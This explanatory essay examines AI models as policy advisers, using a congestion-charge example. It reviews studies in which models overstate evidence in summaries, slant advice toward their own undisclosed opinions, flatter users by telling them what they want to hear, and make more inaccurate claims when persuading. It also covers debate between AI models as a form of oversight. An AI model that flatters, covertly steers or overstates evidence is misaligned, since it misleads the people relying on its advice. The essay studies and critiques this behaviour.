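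The most promising approach is probably practice with feedback, which is also how people learn whether to trust a colleague. The minister, or more realistically the minister's staff, would write down a first estimate, read the advice, write down a final estimate and later find out what happened. After about fifty forecasts, they could compare the accuracy of their first estimates, the advice and their final estimates. If the advice was more accurate than their final estimates, they should move further toward it. If it was less accurate, they know something the adviser doesn't and should keep using that knowledge.

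Staff could learn how far to trust an AI adviser by practising with it on finished trials, such as tests of bus discounts or parking charges, and seeing the true result a minute after making each estimate. Waiting for the results of fifty new policies would take longer than most ministers stay in office. Staff would have to choose trials published after the AI's training ended and turn off its web search. Otherwise its advice might draw on the published results, and staff would learn to trust it more than they should.

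## What condensing and framing do to the advice

Even a minister who has learned exactly how far to trust an adviser can use only what is on the page. Suppose a long analysis of the congestion charge contains these invented findings:

- The charge would probably cut traffic by 12%, though anything from 4% to 18% is plausible.
- The higher figures come from cities with good suburban trains, which the south of the capital lacks.
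- Two of the adviser's ten runs predicted almost no effect, because delivery firms might simply pay and keep driving.
- Higher parking fees might work nearly as well for a tenth of the cost.

The analysis reaches the minister as "A congestion charge would cut traffic by 12%." That is a fair report of the central estimate, but it leaves out the uncertainty, the condition about trains, the disagreement and the cheaper option, any one of which might change the decision.

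The average of several runs is usually a better forecast than a single run, but it doesn't show how much the runs differ. Ten runs that all give 60% have the same average as ten that split evenly between 30% and 90%. If they split, somebody could probably improve the forecast a lot by finding out whatever the two groups differ on, in this case by calling a few delivery firms. A minister who sees only "60%" doesn't know that calling them would help.

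### Broader claims than the evidence supports

AI models often drop such limits when they summarise research. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that turned a finding about the people in a study into one about people in general, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, without mentioning the doses, the 26 weeks or the placebo.

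Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this sort. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one, and so did 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. The rate for Claude's summaries didn't differ significantly from that of the originals. When GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized full medical articles, their summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion, compared with summaries that experts had written for doctors.

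Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made things worse, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion.

Some of these changes are harmless. "Aspirin reduces fever," for example, is a present-tense claim about people in general, and it's true. Peters and Chin-Yee counted departures from the original text and didn't judge whether the evidence supported the broader claim. The newest models they tested date from March 2025.

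Current systems still overstate their evidence, according to *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026). The researchers had seven systems write research reports with citations, then checked whether each main conclusion was stronger than its sources allowed. For each conclusion, one AI model searched the cited sources for support and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge model weighed their findings and scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The table shows the results for one set of 65 questions, counting scores of 3 or more as overstated and scores of 4 or 5 as severely overstated.

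| System | Conclusions overstated | Severely overstated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because, in a check of 73 conclusions, a human reader agreed with only 62% of the judge model's findings of overstatement. But these were long reports with room for caveats, so their conclusions were already too strong before anyone cut them down to a page.

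Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that the problem was worse when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, because the systems dropped qualifications to justify a choice. A minister who asks whether to choose the charge or free buses is asking this sort of question.

One cause is that the systems don't open most of the pages they cite. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When the researchers gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions had a much smaller effect.

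The original report on how an AI system can learn new tasks without losing what it already knows recommended only "soft" protection for old knowledge, although its sources also supported freezing parts of the system completely. The improved version included both options. However, the more careful reports were 30–40% longer, which is a drawback for a minister with ten minutes to read.

Asking a second AI model whether the page looks right may not help much. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated sweeping scientific statements more highly than either experts or the public did. It's probably safer to tell the second model to search the sources for anything that weakens the page's conclusions.

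### A serious possibility

Replacing a number with words saves almost no space and can lead readers to misread a forecast. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, told a State Department planner that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the others who had approved the wording, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. He told the story in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

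Tetlock gave the same range for "a distinct possibility" 75 years later. At the conference that Harvard Kennedy School reported on, he also said that experts like such phrases because a high-status forecaster has little to gain from giving a number ("the best they can do is tie") and could lose their reputation by being wrong.

Misunderstanding an adviser's probability can make the listener's forecast much less accurate. Suppose a calibrated adviser means 65% and the minister understands 20%. The minister's expected Brier score is 0.65 × 0.35 + (0.20 − 0.65)² = 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 from skipping the briefing and answering 50%.

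An AI adviser will give a number whenever asked for one, so vague words are more likely to come from whoever rewrites its answer for a minister.

### Steering without a false statement

A briefing can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Suppose the charge has a 70% chance of cutting traffic by a tenth and would cost drivers £10 a day. One briefing might open with "The charge will probably cut traffic by a tenth, for £10 a day." Another might open, "The charge would cost a daily commuter over £2,000 a year, with a three in ten chance of missing its target." Both are accurate, but few people would guess they describe the same policy.

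Framing is this choice of options, order, emphasis and wording, and a summary can change it without anyone intending to. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that four models changed the tone of the original in about 22% of their summaries of news interviews and product reviews. Most of the changes were to or from a neutral tone, and few turned praise into criticism or the reverse. The summaries also resembled the beginning of the text slightly more than the rest, so a summary may be more likely to omit a caveat on the last page of an analysis. The models were small or old, and the study did not test whether the summaries changed readers' decisions.

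An adviser's own opinion can affect the framing too. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) studied this with six current models and 220 questions that have no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. The researchers first made each model pick a side. In fresh conversations, a user then said which side they leaned towards and asked for help thinking through the question. Two other AI models scored which side each reply supported and how strongly, from −4 to +4.

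Suppose a model picks free buses over the charge when it has to choose. Its reply to a user who favours the buses scores 3, and its reply to a user who favours the charge scores 1, where positive scores favour the buses. The average of the two scores, 2, measures the influence of the model's own opinion. Half the difference between them, 1, measures the influence of the user's opinion. If the model simply agreed with every user, its replies would score 4 and −4, so its own opinion would have an influence of 0 and the user's an influence of 4.

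On 50 questions about public policy, the results were:

| Model | Pull of its own opinion | Pull of the user's opinion | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Only Grok's own opinion had much effect on its policy advice. Three of the models mostly followed the user's opinion, which is also a danger, and the other two rarely reached a verdict. Of the study's five subject areas, the models' own opinions had the most effect on moral dilemmas and the least on policy.

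Across all 220 questions, the replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the model had picked the other side and 16% when it had picked the same side. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never mentioned having a view. For example, Sonnet 5 favoured keeping a small team's code in one place rather than several. It offered to "pressure-test" the view of users on both sides, but both replies ended up supporting its own choice.

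"Covert" describes that reply well, but it fits Grok less well. Grok opened every reply about cancelling student debt with "No." The researchers counted this as undisclosed because Grok didn't present it as an opinion. A reader can easily see which side Grok is on, but may mistake its opinion for a finding.

Pradhan and colleagues also have evidence that the opinions help cause the slant. In the three models whose internals they could access, they found a pattern of activity that showed whether the model agreed with the user. Pushing against that pattern reversed the advice in two of the three. The full-strength push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, but a push half as strong moved its advice in the same direction and left nearly all its replies readable.

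The study didn't include human readers, so it doesn't show how far such replies change people's minds. A transport department could still use the method. Two officials, one leaning towards the charge and the other towards free buses, would ask about the same decision and compare the answers. If both answers favour free buses, the adviser's conclusion doesn't depend on which option the official prefers. The department would still have to find out whether that conclusion comes from the evidence or from the adviser's own opinion.

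### More facts, more persuasion, more mistakes

Asking for more facts isn't a reliable defence against a slanted briefing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had AI models try to change the minds of 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, about as long as the minister's briefing, and moved opinions by roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale. A 200-word written message moved them by about 7 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10. In follow-ups a month after some of the conversations, around two-fifths of the effect remained.

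Of the eight persuasion strategies in the experiments, presenting lots of facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than using no particular strategy. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The extra claims were often wrong. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and an AI fact-checker rated 62% of them accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were rated accurate. That works out to nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two.

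The persuasion doesn't seem to come from false claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Britain's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a model that keeps adding information may run out of reliable facts and start using less reliable ones.

These models had instructions to persuade, which an honest adviser wouldn't have, and all are at least a year and a half old. Even so, a minister should be wary of judging a briefing by how many facts it contains. If officials have time to check only five claims before the meeting, the minister is probably better off with those five than with 25 that nobody has checked.

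### Hearing both sides

In the study of slanted advice, all six models argued for whichever side they were asked to, at nearly full strength and with almost no trace of their own opinions. A minister could therefore ask for the best case for the charge and the best case for free buses, then judge between them.

AI safety researchers have studied this arrangement since 2018, when Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge, while in a consultancy a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about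 a text. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. Debate showed no consistent benefit in later tests without a hidden text.

Carro and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, in which 507 people answered questions on scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. One question was whether the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which it did, or only funded research into them and gave up. People picked an answer, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5 and picked again. Each side of a debate had three turns of up to 100 words, so the whole debate took only a few minutes to read.

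The table compares debate with consultancy. The numbers of people who changed their answers are calculated from the published percentages.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 58% → 68% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 57% → 73% |

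People in the debate group had started below 50%, so their scores might have risen a little if they had just guessed again. But guessing wouldn't explain why 35% of the people who had been wrong switched answers after the debate, compared with 11% of those who had been right. Although people in the consultancy group could question their single adviser, they switched about as often when they had been right (44%) as when they had been wrong (41%), and their confidence rose by 16 points.

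### A harsher test than an honest briefing

The consultancy result doesn't mean that advice from a single adviser is useless. The researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and this alone nearly guarantees a result close to 50%. Suppose the adviser is right with probability *p*, and the listener ends up with the adviser's answer with probability *q*, whether or not it's right. Then

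accuracy = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If the adviser is right half the time, trusting it more doesn't raise the listener's accuracy above 50%. The listener can do better only by telling good arguments from bad ones. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, a listener who ends up with its answer 70% of the time has an accuracy of 66%, and one who always adopts its answer reaches 90%.

The consultant in the experiment argued for the assigned answer, right or wrong, much as a lawyer argues for a client. An honest adviser first decides which answer is more likely, and much of the advice's value comes from that decision. Still, the experiment shows that when an honest adviser is mistaken, the listener may become more confident without noticing anything wrong.

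### How far debate gets people

An accuracy of 57.6% is still far from expert level. With two possible answers, 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers tested as a judge, got 93% of the questions right before reading any debate. If that is the expert benchmark, debate closed about a third of the gap. On questions like these, a minister would have done much better by asking the model for the answer.

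Combining several people's judgments helped. The researchers took people who had read the same debate, put them into groups of three after the fact, and weighted their votes by confidence. These groups went from 45.8% right before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%. In a separate experiment, discussing the debate in small groups didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Ministers who have to settle a question together could reasonably read the arguments and vote before discussing them.

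After a debate, 74% of people who were at least 75% confident were right, compared with 61% overall. A minister who still feels unsure after hearing both sides therefore has a good reason to ask for more time or another opinion.

The evidence that people learned enough to answer a related question is weaker. When the researchers tested people on a different question about the same subject as the debate, 58.4% were right, which could easily be chance. A minister who has heard a good debate about the charge's effect on traffic may still not know what to tell the mayor about exempting electric cars.

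Debate could also work less well on policy than on these questions, which each had one true answer and one false one. The researchers wrote the answers, and no specialists checked them. If the evidence strongly favours the charge, giving free buses the same number of words can make the two options look equally well supported. Two advisers arguing about the charge and the buses also won't mention parking fees unless someone questions the minister's list of options, as some proposed rules for AI advisers would require.

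A better page might give the adviser's own estimate, then the strongest case against it. The minister would benefit from the adviser's accuracy, as in an honest briefing, and would also see an argument that could expose a mistake. Carro and colleagues didn't test this format, but it would take no longer to read than their debates.

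## When the adviser tells people what they want to hear

Including the strongest counterargument in the minister's briefing won't help much if the adviser chose its estimate to please the minister. Sycophancy is the tendency to favour what the person being advised already believes or wants. Human advisers do it to advance their careers, while AI models learn it from the way companies train them.

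### How a model learns to agree

Once a chatbot can write, its developer usually trains it further on human approval. People compare replies and pick the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well with that model. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a study by Anthropic in which models trained to predict human preferences often scored a well-written reply that agreed with a common misconception higher than an accurate one that contradicted it.

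*Helpful, harmless, honest?* points out that assuming the user is right is also an easy way to look helpful. It mentions that models get much worse at simple arithmetic after a user states that 1 + 1 = 956446.

A model can tell people what they want to hear because most questions reveal it. A minister who asks "Why would free buses do more for traffic than a congestion charge?" has shown which answer they prefer, while "How would each policy change traffic in the centre over two years?" would not reveal a preference. TechTarget warns that senior executives are especially exposed to this problem, because their staff already hold back concerns, and a chatbot that seems free of office politics still follows the leader's framing.

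On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, and withdrew it four days later. In the meantime, the model praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main training signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because the users who tried it liked it.

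### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Many people fear that someone who leans slightly towards free buses will ask a chatbot, hear that they are a good idea, and come away much surer and more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They recruited 1,510 American adults online in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others were matters of taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. In one decision, people said how strongly they supported a bill that would raise every household's income by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

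People first said which way they were leaning. For about a third of the decisions, they then made their final choice without talking to a chatbot. For another third, they talked to an ordinary chatbot before choosing, and for the rest they talked to one with extra instructions to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The opening message told the chatbot which way they leaned, unless they edited it. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and the conversations lasted about three minutes, so this was close to a briefing with time for questions.

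The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the person's side.

Yet talking to the adviser brought opposite-leaning people closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chat moved each group roughly 0.1 towards the other, which narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. In the one task with a marginally significant effect in the other direction, people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee.

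On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. Experts who worry about sycophancy would probably have predicted a loss. People also became more confident, including on questions of taste, where nobody can check whether their confidence is justified.

The figure of 0.22 probably overstates how much people changed their minds. Three of the tasks were choices between two options, so anyone who switched had to move to the other side, and even careless switching brought the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's stated certainty on those tasks instead of their choices, the gap narrowed by 0.13.

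The result is still far from what researchers expected. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Most correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82.3% expected it to drive people further apart. The survey raised sycophancy just before asking for the prediction, which may have pushed the answers up.

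The chatbot with the extra instructions raised mostly supporting arguments (77%), and the convergence almost disappeared. The gap between the groups was only 0.03 smaller than with no chat, a difference that could easily be chance. So sycophancy does push people's views apart, and in this experiment a large amount of it roughly cancelled out the useful part of the advice.

One-sided arguments seem to have mattered more than compliments. Of three measures of sycophancy, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how far apart people ended up, and flattering language predicted it worst. It is harder for a minister to notice that the adviser never mentioned the delivery firms than to ignore "What an insightful question".

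Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, though about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Sycophancy has shown no clear trend since 2024.

### Seeing through flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann use a simple mathematical model to explain how slanted advice can bring people together. In their account, listeners expect some flattery and allow for it, much as people do when an estate agent describes a flat as cosy.

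Suppose one minister dislikes the congestion charge and expects it to cut traffic by 6%, while another likes it and expects 14%. They consult the same adviser separately. The adviser's evidence points to 12%, but it shifts its answer by 3 points in the direction each minister prefers, telling the first 9% and the second 15%.

If both ministers know that the adviser shades the estimate by 3 points, each can correct for that and recover the 12%. If each then gives the corrected advice a weight of 0.5, the first minister moves from 6% to 9% and the second from 14% to 13%. The gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 4, as it would have with an honest adviser.

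The table shows what happens when the ministers expect the wrong amount of flattery.

| Actual shading | Shading the ministers expect | What they hear | After their correction | Final estimates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9% and 15% | 12% and 12% | 9% and 13% | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 9% and 15% | 9% and 15% | 7.5% and 14.5% | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 5% and 19% | 8% and 16% | 7% and 15% | 8 |
| 9 | 3 | 3% and 21% | 6% and 18% | 6% and 16% | 10 |

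In general, if *w* is the weight on the corrected advice,

change in gap = *w* × [2 × (actual shading − expected shading) − original gap]

The adviser pushes the two ministers in opposite directions, so the shading counts twice toward the gap between them. The advice drives them apart only when the shading they don't expect is more than half the original gap, which here is 4 points. In this example, even ministers who expect no flattery end up slightly closer together.

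If people in the experiment expected exactly as much flattery as they got, the formula gives the ordinary chatbot's advice a weight of about 0.21 (0.216/1.028), similar to the weight people gave the number in the German school survey. With the same weight, the extra instructions must have added about 0.44 standard deviations of unexpected shading. People would have started to move apart at 0.51 standard deviations, so a somewhat more sycophantic chatbot might have produced the result the researchers predicted.

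Conlon and Schwardmann offer the model to make sense of their results, so its fit with those results doesn't test it. The model does get some support from the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, as you would expect if experience teaches people to discount flattery. But the frequent users also found the chats more useful, so perhaps they paid more attention to them.

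When the amount of flattery is unpredictable, even well-informed listeners learn less from an adviser, although they aren't fooled on average. Without this variation, the best weight to put on the adviser's answer is *U*/(*U* + *V*), where *U* and *V* are the average squared errors of the minister and the adviser. If the flattery varies from one answer to the next, its variance, *F*, makes the advice noisier, and the best weight falls to *U*/(*U* + *V* + *F*). With *U*, *V* and *F* all equal to 16, it falls from a half to a third.

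The model gives a department another reason to have two officials with opposite leanings ask the same question. They would hear 15% and 9%, which average to the adviser's honest estimate of 12%. Real AI advisers may not shade their answers equally in both directions, but the second answer should at least include some of the arguments that the first left out.

### Studies that found harm

People can discount flattery only if they notice it, and in one experiment most didn't. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two prediction programs, each with four planted errors, using a different chatbot for each program. With both chatbots, a separate AI model that had seen the solutions identified what the student had misunderstood. One chatbot then endorsed the misunderstanding, while the other corrected it.

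With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and did significantly worse at the repairs. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of their interactions with it, compared with 3% for the chatbot that corrected them. Even so, they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

The largest set of experiments on harm is about personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 AI models with people who answered the same requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the poster in 51% of cases where readers of a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

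They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than those with the disapproving one, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Half of the people who got sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in a quarrel, compared with three-quarters of those who got disapproving advice.

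These effects were the same whether people thought the advice came from a human or an AI, although they trusted the AI less. The effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective. That is worrying for a minister who turns to an AI because it has no stake in the department's arguments.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports the results most at odds with Conlon and Schwardmann's, because in its experiment an ordinary model caused the harm. The 557 participants did an adapted version of a classic puzzle in which you learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a hidden rule and try to work out what it is. In the original version, many people guess "even numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12, which fits. They can keep testing similar examples forever without finding out that the rule is just "increasing numbers", because every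 example that fits their guess also fits the rule.

Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic AI supplies examples that come from the person's current guess. A person who takes these examples for a fair sample will become surer of the guess without getting closer to the truth, even if they reason perfectly. In the experiment, an unmodified AI model hindered people from discovering the truth and raised their confidence about as much as a model told to be sycophantic.

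The minister could fall into this trap even if everything the adviser says is true. Suppose the minister thinks that congestion charges work everywhere and asks for examples, and the adviser lists five cities where traffic fell. All five have good suburban trains. The minister is now more confident but hasn't learned whether a charge would work in a capital whose southern suburbs have no such trains.

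Longer conversations may be riskier. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models people who become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after talking to a chatbot at length. Even an ideally rational user is vulnerable in their model. Conlon and Schwardmann's ideal listener, by contrast, hears one message and corrects it. Their three-minute experiment can't show the effects of consulting the same chatbot every evening for a year.

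### Better than nothing, worse than honest advice

Most of this disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared the sycophantic adviser with. Bo and colleagues compared it with an adviser that corrected mistakes, and Cheng and colleagues compared it with one that disapproved. Neither study had a group without an AI. Cheng and colleagues also left out a neutral adviser, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Both studies therefore show that a sycophantic adviser is worse than a critical one when the person is wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are consistent with this, since their more sycophantic chatbot helped people less than the ordinary one did.

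Only Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether ordinary, mildly sycophantic advice is better than no advice across a wide range of decisions, and they found that it was. Being better than no advice is a low standard for a government, because a minister without an AI still has officials, and an official could put a neutrally worded question to the same model.

The kind of task also matters. A chatbot can explain how tax brackets work, which many people don't know, so even slanted advice about a tax bill contains plenty that is new to them. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's side to work from, so it can add much less beyond approval. People in the quarrel study also had a real interest in being right, whereas those in the decision study had usually formed their leanings a minute earlier. In the number puzzle, the information consisted of the examples, and sycophancy corrupted all of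 them.

The minister's question about the congestion charge resembles both cases. The adviser knows a lot about traffic that the minister doesn't, which should help. But if the minister has promised free buses in three speeches, admitting a mistake would be closer to apologising after a quarrel than to correcting a tax estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more harm on questions tied to people's identity.

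The studies also seem to disagree about whether people want to be flattered. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality than disapproving ones and were 13% more willing to come back. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both can be true if people dislike both being told off and gushing. If so, competition for customers would keep models about as sycophantic as they are now. That is better than competition making them more sycophantic, but it gives companies little reason to make them more honest.

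### The adviser who is right 19 times in 20

An adviser can please a leader and build an excellent record while recommending disastrous actions. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the economist Scott Page explain how in *Rational sycophants and catastrophic risks* (*PNAS*, 2026). They define a rational sycophant as an adviser who supports actions they expect to be harmful, even though the rewards for good advice and the punishments for bad advice are equally large.

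This can happen when a proposal usually turns out well but is harmful on average. Say the minister wants to launch the congestion charge without first testing the billing system. With a probability of 0.95 all goes well and the city gains 1, in whatever unit you like. With a probability of 0.05 the system collapses, thousands of people get fines they don't owe, and the city loses 40. The expected value is

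0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 40 = −1.05

so the minister should test the system first. But suppose an adviser gains one point of standing for backing a success and loses one for backing a failure. Backing the launch is then worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 points to the adviser. It would stop being worthwhile only if a failure cost the adviser more than 19 times what a success earned, and a career can suffer only so much.

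Honest advisers, by contrast, rarely get credit for their warnings. If the minister launches anyway, the warning looks wrong 19 times in 20, and if the minister cancels the launch, nobody finds out that the warning was right.

Track records don't help much. An adviser who backs ten unrelated gambles like this one has a 60% chance of a perfect record. Suppose the minister initially thinks the adviser's proposals are equally likely to be all safe or all gambles of this kind. After ten successes, the chance that they are gambles is still about 37%.

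Scoring the adviser's probabilities doesn't solve this either. If 95% of launches succeed, an adviser who gives each one a 95% chance of success is perfectly calibrated and can expect a Brier score of 0.0475, which would be excellent in a forecasting contest. But the minister needs to know how bad a failure would be, and a probability of success doesn't include that.

*Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'*, an article from Page's business school, Michigan Ross, lists cases that sycophancy may partly explain, according to the paper. They include the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Vietnam War and General Motors' decision to keep a faulty ignition switch. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because advisers may also have backed the decisions after sincerely misjudging the risk, and outsiders can't tell sycophancy from sincere error.

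Axelrod and Page recommend that leaders judge advisers by the depth and coherence of their reasoning instead of by results, and that formal procedures require considering the worst case. The first recommendation suits human advisers better than AI ones. Current models can write a coherent case for whichever side they are asked to argue, so coherence is weak evidence that their advice is good. Asking for the worst case works for both human and AI advisers. The minister could require every briefing to include what would happen in the worst one case in twenty, and what it would cost.

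The theory is about people with careers to protect, and an AI model has no career. But a company that trained its model on how satisfied ministers were a year after taking its advice would reward the same gambles, because 19 in 20 of those ministers would be delighted.

### What the experiments leave out about power

None of these experiments included anyone powerful. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were members of the public who take online surveys, with a few dollars at stake. Cheng and colleagues also studied ordinary Americans, with an average age of 38, and Bo and colleagues studied 24 students. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy notes that researchers have mostly studied sycophancy in AI as a friend or confidant, and its own researchers are now running an experiment on AI as an adviser on economically important decisions.

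It's hard to guess which way power would change the results. People around a minister have reasons to flatter, so a minister who has survived in politics may be better than most at discounting praise. But a minister who hears little disagreement may no longer know how much of the agreement is genuine. Conlon and Schwardmann's model allows for either, because the outcome depends on the difference between the flattery listeners get and the flattery they expect. A minister who discounts officials' praise but assumes a machine is impartial would be in the second row of the table.

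A minister can also shape the advice in ways that survey participants couldn't. The minister's staff choose the model, write its instructions and can stop using it after an unwelcome answer. They may word the question to get an answer that suits the minister, then present that answer as independent support for what they had already said.

Repeating the 30 decisions with a few hundred senior officials would be inexpensive, and would at least show whether people used to deference correct for it less when it comes from an AI. The experiment should include decisions on which the participants have already defended a policy in public, because those officials would be closest to the minister's position.

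## What happened when officials were briefed on evidence

A few researchers have run experiments on officials, mostly by briefing them on the results of earlier studies. In late 2016, Brazil's newly elected mayors went to a convention in Brasília. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021, *How Research Affects Policy*) invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers. Another 937 mayors got no invitation.

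The session lasted 45 minutes, including 15 for questions. An instructor showed the mayors a sample letter and told them how well such letters had worked in trials. In one trial in Peru, a simple reminder raised tax compliance by 10%. The mayors left with a printed brief with the same information.

Interviewers phoned the mayors and their finance staff 15 to 24 months later to ask whether the town was sending reminders. About 32% of uninvited towns were sending them. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending reminders by 10 percentage points.

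Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited towns with all the uninvited ones. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, and they tended to be younger and better educated, so comparing them with everyone else would have been misleading. The researchers attributed the whole difference between the two groups to the mayors who attended, so an effect of 10 points on those mayors implies a difference of only about 4 points between the groups. The margin of error on the 10 points is wide, from about zero to 21.

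The interviewers also asked people how large they thought the effect of the letters was. Attendees had heard at the session that it was about 12%. In the uninvited group, estimates were 7 points away from this figure on average, and attending reduced that distance by 1.4 points, or a fifth. Nobody has checked whether 12% is right for these towns, so it is unclear whether the session made estimates more accurate.

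The briefing seems to have changed what towns did more than it improved officials' estimates. That makes sense because a mayor who needs money and learns that a cheap letter will probably raise some doesn't have to remember whether the effect was 5% or 12%.

### An easy case

The briefing on the letters had almost everything in its favour. The letters cost little and anger few voters, several trials had found that they work, and a mayor can order them without anyone else's agreement. Town budgets were also under pressure, and an organisation the mayors trusted hosted the session. The minister's congestion charge, by contrast, would annoy drivers from the first day and probably needs other politicians' agreement, and the evidence for it comes from cities that may not resemble the capital.

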